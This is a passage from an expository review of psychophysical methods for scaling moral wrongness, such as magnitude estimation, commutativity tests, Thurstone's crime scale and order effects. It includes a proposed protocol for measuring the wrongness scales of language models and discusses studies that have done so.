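Suppose two people choose their own moduli. One gives a theft 10 and an assault 50, a ratio of 5. The other gives them 100 and 200, a ratio of 2. The ordinary averages are 55 and 125, a ratio of 2.3, which is close to the second person's ratio only because that person used larger numbers. If the second person had answered 1 and 2 instead, still a ratio of 2, the averages would be 5.5 and 26, a ratio of 4.7.

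The geometric mean of *n* answers is the *n*th root of their product, and calculating it is equivalent to averaging their logarithms. It gives a ratio of 3.2 in both cases, because each person's ratio counts equally whatever modulus they chose. It also treats doubling and halving as errors of the same size. If the right answer is 50 and a judge says 25 once and 100 once, the geometric mean is 50, but the ordinary average is 62.5.

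Stevens preferred the median when in doubt, because an occasional observer may give answers arbitrarily far from the rest. He found that it was often close to the geometric mean. The median can also be used when some answers are zero, as is likely for harmless acts, whereas a single zero makes the geometric mean zero.

### Matching wrongness to something else

In cross-modality matching, the observer uses one magnitude to report another, for example by drawing a line whose length matches how wrong an act seems. Since apparent length grows in proportion to actual length, a line three times as long can stand for "three times as wrong". *The Severity of Intermediate Penal Sanctions* (Harlow, Darley and Robinson, 1995) used this kind of matching to scale New Jersey residents' judgements of the severity of 32 criminal sentences, including prison, probation and intensive supervision.

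A judge could also name the prison term that is as severe as an act is wrong. But ten years in prison may not seem ten times as severe as one year. If severity grows as the number of years to the power β, an act *r* times as wrong should get a term *r*^(1/β) times as long. With β = 0.5, an act three times as wrong should get a term nine times as long. The experimenter can estimate β by asking the judge to estimate the severity of various terms, then check whether the terms the judge assigns to acts match the prediction.

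Passing this check doesn't show that the judge's reported ratios are accurate. Birnbaum (1980), in *Comparison of Two Theories of "Ratio" and "Difference" Judgments*, describes the psychologist Attneave's argument that people's sense of number may follow a power law. Suppose a judge squares every ratio before reporting it, so an act three times as wrong gets "nine times". The squaring also raises the estimate of β from 0.5 to 1, so the predicted term is still nine times as long and the check succeeds even though every reported ratio is wrong. Experiments on number perception suggest that the distortion could be large. With an exponent typical of that research, a person who says "seven times" perceives a ratio of about 3.8.

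### Judging differences while reporting ratios

In 1961 Torgerson suggested that people perceive only one relation between two stimuli and use it whether an experimenter asks about ratios or about differences. *Symmetry, direct measurement, and Torgerson's conjecture* (Narens, 2006) describes part of his evidence, an experiment by Garner. Listeners set the loudness of a tone between two others, first to make the two differences equal and then to make the two ratios equal. If the outer tones had loudness values of 1 and 9, the middle tone should be set to 5 for equal differences and 3 for equal ratios. But 13 of the 18 listeners chose the same setting both times.

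According to Birnbaum, magnitude estimation with one reference act can't detect this because a worse act increases both the ratio to the reference and the difference from it, so the two instructions produce the same ranking. The experimenter has to vary both acts. For example, if four acts have wrongness values of 1, 3, 4 and 7, the ratio of 4 to 1 is larger than the ratio of 7 to 3, but the difference between 7 and 3 is larger than the difference between 4 and 1. A judge who perceives both ratios and differences must therefore rank these two pairs in opposite orders under the two instructions.

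Birnbaum reanalysed nine experiments with designs of this kind, on sensations such as heaviness and pitch but also on how likeable various personality traits are. The two instructions produced almost the same ranking of pairs. The reported ratios were roughly an exponential function of the reported differences:

reported ratio = exp(*b*(*s*(A) − *s*(B))) = exp(*b* × *s*(A)) / exp(*b* × *s*(B))

where *s* is the perceived value and *b* is a constant. The right-hand side shows why such answers look like real ratios. If A comes out as twice B, and B as three times C, then A comes out as six times C, although the judge has only subtracted. Two of the experiments asked how many times as far east or west one American city is as another. Easterliness has no natural zero, so these ratios have no meaning, but the answers fitted a ratio model well.

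The constant *b* depends partly on the instructions. In an experiment by Veit on shades of grey, an answer of 100 meant that two shades were equally dark. The largest average answer was 531 when the examples in the instructions ran from 25 to 400, and 735 when they ran from 12.5 to 800. So for the same pair of greys, one was rated 5.3 times as dark as the other with the first set of examples and 7.4 times as dark with the second.

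The main rival theory holds that people perceive ratios but distort them when reporting them as numbers. With the exponent for this distortion set to the value found in earlier research, the theory fitted all nine experiments worse than the subtraction theory did. When Birnbaum allowed an exponent about twice as large, the subtraction theory still fitted better in eight. The exception was likeableness, the closest of the nine to a moral judgement, so the case against perceived ratios is weaker for wrongness than for loudness.

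Birnbaum also found that people seem to use real ratios when they compare differences. A zero difference has a clear meaning even when the scale itself has no zero. An experimenter could therefore ask, "How many times as large is the gap in wrongness between the assault and the theft as the gap between the theft and the lie?" The answers could support an interval scale without requiring a zero point for wrongness.

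### Why ratings often look like logarithms

Researchers who collect both ratings and magnitude estimates often get something like this:

| | Lie | Theft | Assault | Kidnapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Magnitude estimate | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |

The magnitude estimate doubles with each extra point on the rating scale, so the rating is a logarithmic function of the estimate. Stevens reported a curve bending in the same direction for nine kinds of sensation and attributed the bend to the ratings. In his view, people notice small differences more easily among weak stimuli, so they spread weak stimuli over too many categories. If he is right, the gap between the assault and the kidnapping is four times the gap between the lie and the theft. According to the subtraction theory, the judge perceives the four acts as equally spaced, so the two gaps are equal. On this theory,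 the curve comes from the magnitude estimates, because people give them in multiples such as "twice", "four times" and "eight times".

The curve fits both accounts, so an experimenter can't use it to determine which gaps are right. A rating scale with too low a ceiling would also flatten the top of the curve, even if the judge perceived ratios perfectly.

Paired comparisons don't settle the matter either. The Bradley-Terry model can be written using differences between values *s* or, equivalently, ratios between values π = exp(*s*). Stevens suspected that for sensations like loudness, a judge's impressions fluctuate in proportion to their size. Equal steps on a Thurstone scale would then be equal ratios of sensation. He used the term "logarithmic interval scale" for a scale that fixes only which ratios are equal. Replacing each value *x* on such a scale with *ax*^*b*, where *a* and *b* are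 positive, gives an equally valid version, so an act that is "three times as wrong" on one version can be nine times as wrong on another.

### Commutativity and multiplicativity

Krantz and Shepard developed what *Cross-modal commutativity of magnitude productions of loudness and brightness* calls relation theory, in which people judge the ratio between two sensations rather than the size of each one. In 1996 Narens turned the assumptions behind such judgements into testable conditions. Let *f*₂(*x*), *f*₃(*x*) and *f*₆(*x*) be the acts that a judge calls two, three and six times as wrong as *x*.

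Commutativity requires that *f*₃(*f*₂(*x*)) = *f*₂(*f*₃(*x*)). If the judge picks an act twice as wrong as act *x*, and then one three times as wrong as that, the result must be the same as when the two steps are reversed. Multiplicativity requires that both results also equal *f*₆(*x*), the act that the judge calls six times as wrong as *x*.

Suppose the experimenter starts with a theft of £100 and asks three judges to name the sums that would make the theft worse by these factors:

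| Instruction | First judge | Second judge | Third judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Twice", then "three times" | £400, then £3,600 | £400, then £3,600 | £200, then £700 |
| "Three times", then "twice" | £900, then £3,600 | £900, then £3,600 | £600, then £1,200 |
| "Six times" | £3,600 | £2,500 | £1,000 |

The first judge passes both tests, the second passes only commutativity, and the third fails both. The third judge doubles the sum for "twice" but adds £500 for "three times", so the final sum depends on which instruction comes first.

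Narens proves that if commutativity and some technical conditions hold, there is a ratio scale on which each instruction multiplies wrongness by a fixed constant. "Twice" multiplies it by *c*₂, "three times" by *c*₃, and so on. If multiplicativity holds as well, the constants can be the numbers named in the instructions, with *c*₂ = 2 and *c*₃ = 3.

If only commutativity holds, there is therefore still a ratio scale, but the judge's number words don't match its ratios. "Twice as wrong" means the same ratio wherever the judge starts, but neither the instruction nor the productions alone establish how large that ratio is. The productions would fit just as well if all the scale values and constants were squared. For the second judge, setting *c*₂ to 2 makes wrongness grow as the square root of the sum. Then *c*₃ = 3 but *c*₆ = 5, so "six times" means five times on this scale.

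People are usually like the second judge. In *Empirical evaluation of axioms fundamental to Stevens's ratio-scaling approach* (Ellermeier and Faulhammer, 2000), ten listeners adjusted tones by these factors, 15 times for each instruction. Commutativity held in 17 of 19 tests, but multiplicativity failed in 16 of those 17. On average, doubling and then tripling the loudness produced a tone about 5 decibels above the one for "six times", and even above the one for "seven times". Later experiments found the same pattern for brightness, circle size, tone duration and pitch intervals, according to the review in *Cross-modal and intra-modal commutativity of magnitude productions* (Ellermeier and Kattner, 2026).

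Commutativity is consistent with Torgerson's idea. A judge who adds one step for "twice" and two steps for "three times" gets the same result whichever instruction comes first. Taking logarithms turns any ratio scale of this kind into a scale of differences, on which each instruction adds a constant instead of multiplying by one. Narens also shows that if a single ratio scale covers both ratio and difference instructions, then increasing loudness by one of each must give the same result in either order. In an experiment he reports, four of six listeners passed this test.

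Luce, Steingrimsson and Narens extended commutativity to productions that go from one dimension to another and back. For wrongness, an experimenter could ask how many days of unlawful confinement would be twice as wrong as stealing £1,000, then ask for the theft that is three times as wrong as that confinement. If asking for three times first and then twice leads to the same amount of money, theft and confinement may share one scale. When Ellermeier and Kattner ran this kind of test with sound and light, commutativity failed in 9 of 26 tests, but in only 2 of 26 when participants stayed within one sense. The two researchers suggest that people use different internal reference points when they switch between senses.

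### Scale invariance

Scale invariance means that the relative scale values stay the same when the experimenter changes the modulus, the units or the other items shown. Suppose a model gives an assault 50 when theft is set at 10. With theft set at 100, it should give the assault 500. If it answers 300, the ratio of assault to theft has fallen from 5 to 3, and the two answers alone don't show which ratio is right. The ratio between two thefts also shouldn't change when the prompt gives the sums in pence instead of pounds, or when the experimenter adds a massacre to the list.

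A third act helps to show how much of the scale survives a failure:

| | Theft | Assault | Murder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft set at 10 | 10 | 50 | 250 |
| Theft set at 100, invariant | 100 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Theft set at 100, evenly compressed | 100 | 300 | 900 |
| Theft set at 100, unevenly compressed | 100 | 300 | 2,500 |

In the third row, the ratios of 5 and 25 have become 3 and 9. Every logarithm is 68 per cent of its former size, so the assault is still halfway between the theft and the murder on a logarithmic scale. This change could still be consistent with a logarithmic interval scale. In the last row, the assault is only about a third of the way from the theft to the murder on the logarithmic scale, so even the proportions of the logarithmic gaps are not stable.

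People also drift away from the modulus. *Absolute scaling of sensory magnitudes* (Zwislocki and Goodman, 1980) reviews experiments in which listeners kept to the modulus for sounds close to the reference. For sounds much further away, their answers moved towards the numbers people give without a modulus. In one experiment, listeners learned at the start that a certain tone counted as 10. They kept hearing it without the label, and by the end they were giving it an average of 2.08.

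### A protocol for a language model

An experiment could use 20 acts, seven of which are thefts that differ only in the sum: £10, £30, £100, £300, £1,000, £3,000 and £10,000. Answers may drift for acts far from the reference, so the experiment should use several references, such as a mild, a moderate and a severe act. None should be harmless, because "five times as wrong" means nothing if the reference isn't wrong at all. The AI should also judge each reference once against itself, and its answer should equal the modulus.

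Each prompt states the reference and its modulus and asks for a number from zero up, with no upper limit. It shouldn't include sample answers, given their effect on judgements of the shades of grey. Suitable moduli are 10, 100 and a few unusual numbers such as 7, 37 and 43. Each question needs a new conversation, with no earlier questions or answers. Otherwise a model that answered 50 when theft was set at 10 can multiply that answer by ten when theft is set at 100. A separate run that puts all the acts in one list would show whether the other acts affect the answers.

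An answer such as 350 may take several tokens, and a first token of "3" could be the start of 3, 35 or 350. First-token probabilities therefore don't give the distribution of whole answers, and the experimenter has to sample repeatedly at a temperature above zero. Taking 25 samples of each combination of 20 acts, three references and five moduli requires 7,500 prompts. If the logarithms of the answers have a standard deviation of 0.4, 25 samples give a standard error of 0.08. This is precise enough to distinguish a ratio of 5 from a ratio of 3, but reliably detecting a 10 per cent difference would take about 350 samples of each combination.

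If *N* is the answer for act A, with modulus *M* for reference R, the experimenter can then fit

ln *N* = γ ln *M* + *s*(A) − *s*(R)

Scale invariance requires γ = 1 and the same values of *s* for every modulus and reference. If γ = 0, the modulus has no effect on the model's answers. In the example of the theft and the assault, a tenfold increase in the modulus raised the answer only sixfold, so γ = 0.78.

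A model can pass this test while often copying the modulus. Suppose it rates an assault as five times as wrong as a theft, the reference act, in 70 per cent of its answers and repeats the modulus in the other 30 per cent. The geometric mean of its answers is then 5^0.7, or about 3.1, times the modulus, whatever the modulus is, so γ is still 1. The experimenter therefore has to count how often the answer equals the modulus, especially for acts that the model always picks as worse than the reference in paired comparisons.

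The unusual moduli help to detect heaping, the clustering of answers at round numbers. A ratio of 5 should give 185 with a modulus of 37 and 215 with a modulus of 43. If the model rounds both answers to 200, the ratio is 5.4 with the first modulus and 4.7 with the second.

The thefts are graded by the sum stolen, so the answers should rise with the sum. *A Stevens's Power Law Check-up* (2026) applies the same idea to the way GPT-5.5 reads charts. It varies a visual quantity over a controlled range and fits an exponent to the model's estimates. With thefts, the exponent should be the same for every modulus and reference. An experimenter can also compare it with the exponent from ordinary ratings. When Marks and Vollberg had nine models rate sums of money one at a time, the exponents ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. At 0.01, doubling the sum raises the rating by less than 1 per cent.

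An exponent of exactly 1 would be suspicious, because the model may just be dividing one amount of money by the other. Simple arithmetic would also pass the commutativity and multiplicativity tests, since a model that multiplies the amount by whatever number is in the prompt gets from £100 to £600 whether it multiplies by 2 and then 3, by 3 and then 2, or by 6 at once. Testing other quantities, such as hours of unlawful confinement, would help, because a model that only does arithmetic will give an exponent of 1 for all of them. Injuries described in words, from a bruise to the loss of an eye, give the model no quantities to divide.

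For the two formal tests, the experimenter asks for a theft twice as wrong as stealing £100, then starts a new conversation and asks for one three times as wrong as the theft given in the answer. The experimenter also runs these steps in reverse order and asks directly for a theft six times as wrong as stealing £100. Ellermeier and Faulhammer suggest also comparing "twice, then six times" with "three times, then four times", so that both sequences have two steps. The number of repeats matters because failing to find a difference doesn't show that two results are equal. With 15 repeats per sequence, only 10 of Ellermeier and Kattner's 26 tests within one sense favoured commutativity by more than three to one.

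To test for subtraction, the experimenter can ask about all 49 ordered pairs of seven acts twice, once for ratios and once for differences. If the answers rank the pairs in the same order both times, the reported ratios add no information about the acts beyond the differences. Examining the model's internal representations is unlikely to replace these tests. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) found that two language models represent magnitudes on a roughly logarithmic scale in every layer tested, but the layers where this pattern was strongest played no detectable part in the models' comparisons.

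## What the methods found with human judges

### Thurstone's scale of crimes

Thurstone built an early wrongness scale in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927). He gave 266 University of Chicago students all 171 possible pairs of 19 offences, which ranged from vagrancy to homicide. They had to underline the more serious offence in each pair, even if they were guessing.

Thurstone began by assuming that every offence has the same spread, as in Case V. He converted the share of students who chose one offence over another into a *z* value, then combined each offence's *z* values into a scale value. Vagrancy ranked as the least serious, so he set it at zero. Seduction scored 2.27 and forgery 1.56. All four sex offences on the list ranked as more serious than every property offence.

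To check the scale, he estimated a separate spread for each offence and worked out what share of students should choose it over each of the others. The spreads were 0.438 for seduction and 0.613 for forgery, so the predicted share for seduction over forgery is

Φ((2.273 − 1.562) / √(0.438² + 0.613²)) = Φ(0.94) = 0.83

The actual share was 82 per cent. Many other predictions were even closer, though some were off by 6 or 7 percentage points and a few by 8 or 9. The test is fairly demanding because 36 unknowns have to reproduce 171 shares.

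The two offences at the top of the scale fitted less well. When students compared them directly, 56 per cent judged homicide more serious than rape, but rape did better against the other 17 offences and got the higher scale value. Strong stochastic transitivity rules this out, because it requires that if homicide beats rape, homicide does at least as well as rape against every other offence. Thurstone thought the reversal might be due to chance, which is possible, since 56 per cent is only about two standard errors above 50.

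A bigger problem is that each student judged each pair only once. If 82 per cent of students would always choose seduction and 18 per cent would always choose forgery, the scale puts the two offences as far apart as it would if every student chose seduction 82 per cent of the time. The distances reflect both disagreement between students and each student's own uncertainty, which can't be separated with these data. Thurstone called the step from one judge to a group a weak point in his argument.

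### Ratios between crimes

Thurstone's scale has no natural zero, so it can't show whether one offence is twice as serious as another. In the 1960s, several researchers asked people for ratios directly. In *Measurement of Moral Judgment* (1962), the Swedish psychologist Gösta Ekman compared the two approaches and found that the scale from paired comparisons was roughly a logarithmic function of the scale from direct estimates.

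Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang, two American criminologists, collected both category ratings and magnitude estimates for *The Measurement of Delinquency* (1964). Their judges included police officers, juvenile court judges and university students. Stevens discussed the results in *A Metric for the Social Consensus* (1966). The groups largely agreed on the ratios of seriousness between offences, and the category ratings grew roughly with the logarithm of the magnitude estimates. As with loudness and brightness, this curve doesn't show which method gives the right gaps between offences. For thefts, seriousness grew as the sum stolen raised to a power of about 0.17, so a thief would have to steal about 60 times as much for the crime to seem twice as serious.

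### Whether seriousness scores can be added

Sellin and Wolfgang added the scores up to create an index of delinquency. In their system, a killing counts 26 points, an injury that needs hospital treatment counts 7, and a theft of less than $10 counts 1, so 26 of these thefts count as much as a killing. Critics, including Wagner and Pease in *On Adding Up Scores of Offence Seriousness* (1978), challenged the assumption that several offences together are as serious as the sum of their scores.

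Part of the problem is the type of scale. An injury that puts the victim in hospital scores 7 and a killing scores 26, so four such injuries total 28, slightly more than the killing. If the scores form a ratio scale, changing the unit multiplies them all by the same number, and the four injuries still total more. But if they form only a logarithmic interval scale, squaring them gives an equally valid set of scores. Each injury then scores 49, so the four total 196, far less than the killing's 676.

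Even a ratio scale wouldn't settle whether a second victim adds as much to the wrongness of an attack as the first. The second might add less, just as doubling a light's intensity doesn't make it look twice as bright. Testing this requires experiments such as Birnbaum's work on combined deeds.

Scores from a later survey, the US National Survey of Crime Severity, suggest that seriousness grows much more slowly than the number of victims. *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains* (DeScioli, Asao and Kurzban, 2012) used benchmarks from this survey in an experiment. A fatal stabbing scores 35, and a bomb that kills 20 people scores 70. If the score rose in proportion to the number of deaths, the bombing would score about 700.

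Prison sentences show a similar pattern. In one experiment in *Reluctance to Downplay*, people chose sentences for someone who attacked one person with a knife and for someone who attacked two. Those who saw the one-victim case first gave the attacker with two victims a sentence 1.39 times as long on average. Years in prison do not directly measure seriousness, but the two-victim attack would count as twice as serious only if the severity of a sentence grew roughly as the square of its length.

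In three studies with 426 participants, Rottman and Young (2019) found that the judged wrongness of harmful acts depends on the amount of harm, while the judged wrongness of impure acts depends much less on the amount of impurity. A rule for combining the wrongness of several assaults may therefore fail for impure acts.

A defender of the index can reply that it measures what crime does to a city. Two deaths are twice as many as one, whatever people think of a murderer who kills twice. On this view, the judges only supply a weight for each incident, and adding the weights is a policy choice. This defence is reasonable, but it means the total no longer measures how serious people would judge all the crimes together to be.

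### Ratings with and without a benchmark

In *How to show that a cruel prank is worse*, Chituc, Crockett and Scholl report the nine experiments in which a cruel prank's wrongness ratings matched or exceeded a war crime's. They explain the result by comparing wrongness with size. Someone who calls a dog "big" usually means big for a house pet. Similarly, a person who sees only the prank may rate it as very wrong for a prank, while someone who sees only the war crime may compare it with other atrocities. The title recalls a 1999 demonstration by Birnbaum, in which one group's average rating of the size of the number 9 was higher than another group's rating of 221.

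Magnitude estimation avoids this by giving everyone the same reference act. Chituc and colleagues also applied it to a recent study of moral luck, which concerns whether a person deserves more blame when the same conduct happens to turn out badly. With magnitude estimates instead of labelled ratings, the findings supported nearly the opposite conclusion. The choice of scale can therefore affect which theory an experiment supports, even when no single rating looks absurd.

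The choice of scale can also affect comparisons between groups. Chituc and Scholl ran four experiments on anger for *The El Greco Fallacy, this Time with Feeling* (2025). Women reported more intense anger than men on labelled scales, but the difference disappeared on a psychophysical scale designed for comparing groups. Two groups, or two language models, can give different average ratings because they use the labels differently.

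DeScioli and colleagues tried a compromise, a rating scale with benchmarks. In their first experiment, 151 students rated wrongs from 0 to 100, with six crimes from the severity survey marked along the scale. A noise disturbance stood at 1, an assault with a lead pipe at 10, a stabbing that causes injury at 20 and the bombing at 70. The average ratings ran from 3 for using marijuana to 20 for injuring someone, which left most of the scale free for worse acts.

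The ratings were still less sensitive than direct choices. DeScioli and colleagues also compared wrongs committed as a means to an end with wrongs that are only a foreseeable side effect. For example, one woman takes heroin to relieve her backache, while another wants aspirin but has to swallow some heroin pills too because she can't tell them apart. Across 12 kinds of offence, ratings showed a reliable difference for eight at most. When people had to choose the worse of the two, they picked the one committed as a means for all 12.

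The choice of method can reverse the order of acts on a wrongness scale as well as change the distances between them. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues ran six studies with 719 participants on sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can harm one person to save several others. Which of two actions people judged more moral could depend on the task and on how they evaluated the actions.

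### Agreement between the left and the right

In *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations*, Blumenau and Lauderdale (2023) applied paired comparison to the Moral Foundations Vignettes. They used 74 of the scenes, lightly edited, with 1,598 people in the UK and 2,375 in the US. Each person saw six random pairs and said which act was worse or that the two were about the same. People said the two were about the same in 26 per cent of comparisons in the UK and 32 per cent in the US.

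The ordinary Bradley-Terry model has no place for ties, so Blumenau and Lauderdale used a version with thresholds. In its simplest form, with a single threshold *c*, the log-odds of naming A as worse, rather than giving either of the other two answers, are

*s*(A) − *s*(B) − *c*

Suppose people call two equally wrong acts "about the same" 30 per cent of the time. Then *c* is 0.62. If act A is 1 unit worse than act B, the model predicts that 59 per cent of answers will name A, 24 per cent will be ties and 17 per cent will name B.

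Six answers are far too few to scale one person's judgements, so the model pools people into groups. It also treats each act's value as the average for its moral foundation plus a deviation for that act. People judged breaches of loyalty and authority less wrong on average than breaches of care, fairness and sanctity. But the foundations explained only 37 per cent of the variation between acts in the UK and 31 per cent in the US, so most of the variation was between acts that violate the same foundation. Blumenau and Lauderdale warn against concluding that loyalty and authority matter less in general, because the scenes are not a representative sample of possible violations.

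They then estimated separate values for people on the left and the right. The correlation between the two sets was 0.94 in the UK and 0.91 in the US. For the most extreme groups, it was 0.61 in the UK and 0.82 in the US. The UK figure is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.26 to 0.87, because only 4.5 per cent of respondents placed themselves at either extreme. The correlation between the values for Trump voters and Biden voters was 0.95.

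Correlation suits an interval scale because it doesn't depend on the zero point or the unit. But the two groups' scale values can correlate highly even if one group sees larger gaps between acts than the other, or if the groups disagree about a few acts.

People agreed much less about abstract principles. In a second experiment, 2,321 Americans compared general statements from a standard questionnaire, such as that "someone was harmed" or that someone showed a lack of respect for authority. The correlation between the left's and the right's answers fell to 0.35, and between the two extremes to 0.05. Asking people which principles matter to them is therefore a poor way to predict which acts they will judge worse. For example, liberals said sanctity mattered little to them but still objected to specific acts that violate it.

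### Whether individuals have a consistent order

Groups can agree closely even if their members are inconsistent, so some researchers have studied how individuals compare wrongs. *Moral severity is represented as a domain general magnitude* reports both the distance effect and a semantic congruity effect in response times. The semantic congruity effect means that people answer faster when the question matches the items. For example, they choose the larger of two large animals faster than the larger of two small ones.

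This is further evidence that people compare wrongs much as they compare sizes, but neither effect shows that their judgements form an interval scale. People also show a distance effect with letters of the alphabet, which have only an order.

In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, Regenwetter and colleagues tested transitivity directly. All 28 participants' choices fit a model in which a person has one transitive order of preference and makes errors when choosing, which amounts to weak stochastic transitivity. A version with tighter limits on the error rate performed poorly. Their choices were therefore consistent with a stable order, but often departed from it.

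The result supports a ranking for each person, but not necessarily distances between the ranked items. With only 28 people, it also can't rule out that a small minority have circular preferences.

### The direction effect

People distinguish less between two wrongs when they judge the worse one first. *Reluctance to Downplay*, by Geiser, Silver and Small, begins with two real cases. One was a film producer accused of violent sexual assault by more than 80 women, and the other was a comedian accused of milder misconduct by five. The 1,168 participants chose a punishment for each man, from 0 for none to 10 for the death penalty. Those who judged the comedian first gave the producer 2.93 points more than the comedian on average, and 6 per cent of them gave both men the same punishment. Among those who judged the producer first, the average difference was 2.09 points, and 17 per cent gave both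 men the same punishment.

The effect also appears when the scale has no upper limit. In a second experiment, 585 people chose prison sentences for pairs of crimes that differed in the number of victims or targets, such as robbing one shop or several. Those who started with the lesser crime added 6.5 years on average for the worse one, while those who started with the worse crime took off only 2.3 years for the lesser one. When the worse crime came first, people gave both crimes the same sentence 63 per cent of the time, and the average ratio between the sentences was 1.17. When the lesser crime came first, the figures were 23 per cent and 1.42.

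In magnitude estimation, the judge always starts from a reference. If the reference is a severe act, the judge has to scale down for most of the other acts, and the estimates may come out too close together. An experiment with only one reference wouldn't reveal this compression.

An order effect could arise simply because outrage at the first case carries over to the next. To rule this out, Geiser and colleagues showed both cases side by side and varied only the question. Some participants had to say which case was more wrong or deserved more punishment, and others which was less wrong or deserved less. Everyone could also answer that the two were equal:

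| Judgement | Said "equal" when the question was "more" | Said "equal" when the question was "less" |
|---|---|---|
| Which should receive more/less punishment (five pairs of crimes) | 35% | 60% |
| Which is more/less morally wrong (the same five pairs) | 77% | 85% |
| Which should receive more/less punishment (drunk driver kills one or three people) | 27% | 46% |
| Which would receive more/less punishment in court (the same two drivers) | 12% | 17% |

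The last difference is small enough to be due to chance. Geiser and colleagues think people avoid saying that a crime is less bad because they may seem to be downplaying the crime. A prediction about a court reveals less about the speaker's morals, so the effect should shrink, as it did. In another experiment, with 12 kinds of offence, the effect was largest for offences such as school shootings and sexual assault, where people thought a lack of concern was a sign of a bad person.

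A final experiment tested whether such answers affect a speaker's reputation. Participants read about someone discussing two celebrities, one of whom had assaulted far more people than the other. When the question was whether the worse offender deserved more punishment, participants rated the speaker as more moral for saying yes (5.5 on a seven-point scale) than for saying no (3.6). When the question was whether the other offender deserved less punishment, they rated the speaker as less moral for saying yes (4.4) than for saying no (5.2), even though saying yes to either question ranks the offenders the same way.

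This supports the explanation, but Geiser and colleagues acknowledge others. Calling one terrible act "less wrong" than another may simply sound odd, like calling one of two giants "less tall". Predictions about courts are also less subjective than personal opinions.

The direction of the question rarely reverses the order, but it can change the distances. In the five-pair experiment, only about 1 per cent of answers favoured harsher punishment for the lesser crime, whether the question used "more" or "less". We can roughly illustrate the change in distance by applying the threshold model to the pooled punishment answers. With "more", 63.8 per cent favoured harsher punishment for the worse crime and 1.4 per cent for the lesser one, which puts the two 2.4 apart. With "less", the shares were 38.6 and 1.5 per cent, and the distance falls to 1.9. The threshold also rises, from 1.8 to 2.3, so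 in this model a greater readiness to call crimes equal accounts for only some of the extra ties.

DeScioli and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in 2012. They compared doing something wrong with letting the same kind of wrong happen, which people usually judge less harshly. When students rated the failure to act before the action, they rated the action as worse for all 12 kinds of offence. When they rated the action first, the difference disappeared for four of the 12. The benchmarks on the rating scale didn't prevent this order effect.

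### Using human judgements as a benchmark

The order of everyday wrongs is the easiest part of the human data to compare with a language model. For the Moral Foundations Vignettes, an experimenter could test whether a model's scale is as close to the American public's as the scales of liberals and conservatives are to each other. However, Blumenau and Lauderdale's correlation of 0.91 is an estimate for the underlying values, corrected for noise in the answers. A simple correlation between two sets of average ratings would be lower for the same level of agreement, so the model's correlation needs the same correction.

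Distances are harder to compare because Thurstone's distances, like Blumenau and Lauderdale's, depend partly on how much people disagree with each other, whereas a single language model's choice probabilities come from one judge. If a model puts two acts twice as far apart as the public does, that may be because its choices are more consistent than a crowd's. Comparing ratios of distances avoids this problem only if disagreement among people affects all pairs in much the same way. A better comparison would use people who each judge the same pairs many times, as in Regenwetter and colleagues' experiment.

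That experiment also gives a standard for judging a model's consistency. None of the 28 participants clearly violated weak stochastic transitivity, so a model that clearly did would be unusual. Violating the strong condition would be less unusual, since Thurstone's students, as a group, may have done so in their judgements of homicide and rape.

The wording of the question has to match too. Thurstone asked about seriousness, Blumenau and Lauderdale about wrongness, and Geiser and colleagues about both wrongness and punishment. In the five-pair experiment, people asked which crime was "more wrong" usually answered that the two were equally wrong, even though the pairs included killing one person versus killing three. They chose equal punishment far less often. A model that answers "equally wrong" for such pairs may therefore be close to human opinion, but comparing its answer with the punishments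 people chose would make it look insensitive to the number of victims. Leaving out a tie option would hide this problem, because the judge would have to pick one act even if both seemed equally wrong.

Agreement with people also doesn't guarantee that a scale is right. The direction effect shows that human judgements can shift with the form of the question, so a model that copied them perfectly would have the same fault. Thurstone was measuring how serious his students thought the offences were, and he noted that their views might be quite wrong by some objective standard.

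## Rating prompts compared with paired comparisons in language models

Researchers usually use rating prompts to measure how wrong a language model judges an act to be. Paired comparisons require more prompts. Several recent experiments help show whether they also produce a better scale, although the most direct tests used political texts and news posts instead of moral scenes.

### How researchers collect moral ratings

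In 2025, Kirgis gave 116 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes to 21 models from six companies. Kirgis sent each vignette in a separate request so that earlier ratings couldn't influence later ones. The prompt asked for a numerical rating before any optional comment, so the comment couldn't affect the rating.

Kirgis's probability-weighted ratings used only the three most probable answers. Kirgis could calculate them for only seven of the 21 models: both xAI models and the five OpenAI models that don't reason before answering. For the other 14, Kirgis averaged ten separate answers.

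Both methods lose some information. Suppose a model gives "4" a probability of 0.50, "3" 0.30, "2" 0.15 and "1" 0.05. The weighted rating is 3.25 over all four answers but 3.20 over the top three, because the missing 5 per cent counts as zero, or "not at all wrong". That error is small, but ten sampled answers are much less precise. In the earlier example, the weighted ratings were 3.99 for the husband and 3.80 for the professor, a gap of 0.19. With ten answers for each act, the standard error of the gap is 0.13, so the experiment could easily find no gap, or one twice as large.

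Compared with the Americans who originally rated the vignettes, the models on average rated breaches of care, fairness and liberty as more wrong, and breaches of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less wrong. Kirgis interprets this as a liberal slant. But part of the pattern could come from how models use the scale. An average over 30 people rarely gets close to 0 or 4, because a few people usually disagree, while a single model can answer 0 or 4 every time. A model that ranked the acts as people do could therefore still rate serious acts higher and mild ones lower than the human average. Blumenau and Lauderdale found that people judge breaches of loyalty and authority less harshly, so using more of the scale would produce differences in the direction Kirgis found. It would also explain why all the models except Meta's and xAI's rated breaches of social convention at almost exactly 0.

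Stretching doesn't explain the result for sanctity, which people judge more severely but the models rated below the human average. Paired comparisons could help distinguish between the two explanations, because they don't depend on how readily a judge uses the ends of a scale.

Experimenters can also score a model's judgement without asking it for a number. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) adds up the probabilities a model gives to 14 approving words, such as "acceptable" and "right", and subtracts the total for 14 disapproving words, such as "unacceptable" and "wrong". This works well for telling good acts from bad ones, such as comforting a crying child and mocking one. It would work less well as a wrongness scale, because a model can be equally certain that a small lie and a murder are wrong, and both would then score close to −1.

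### Heaping and probability-weighted scores

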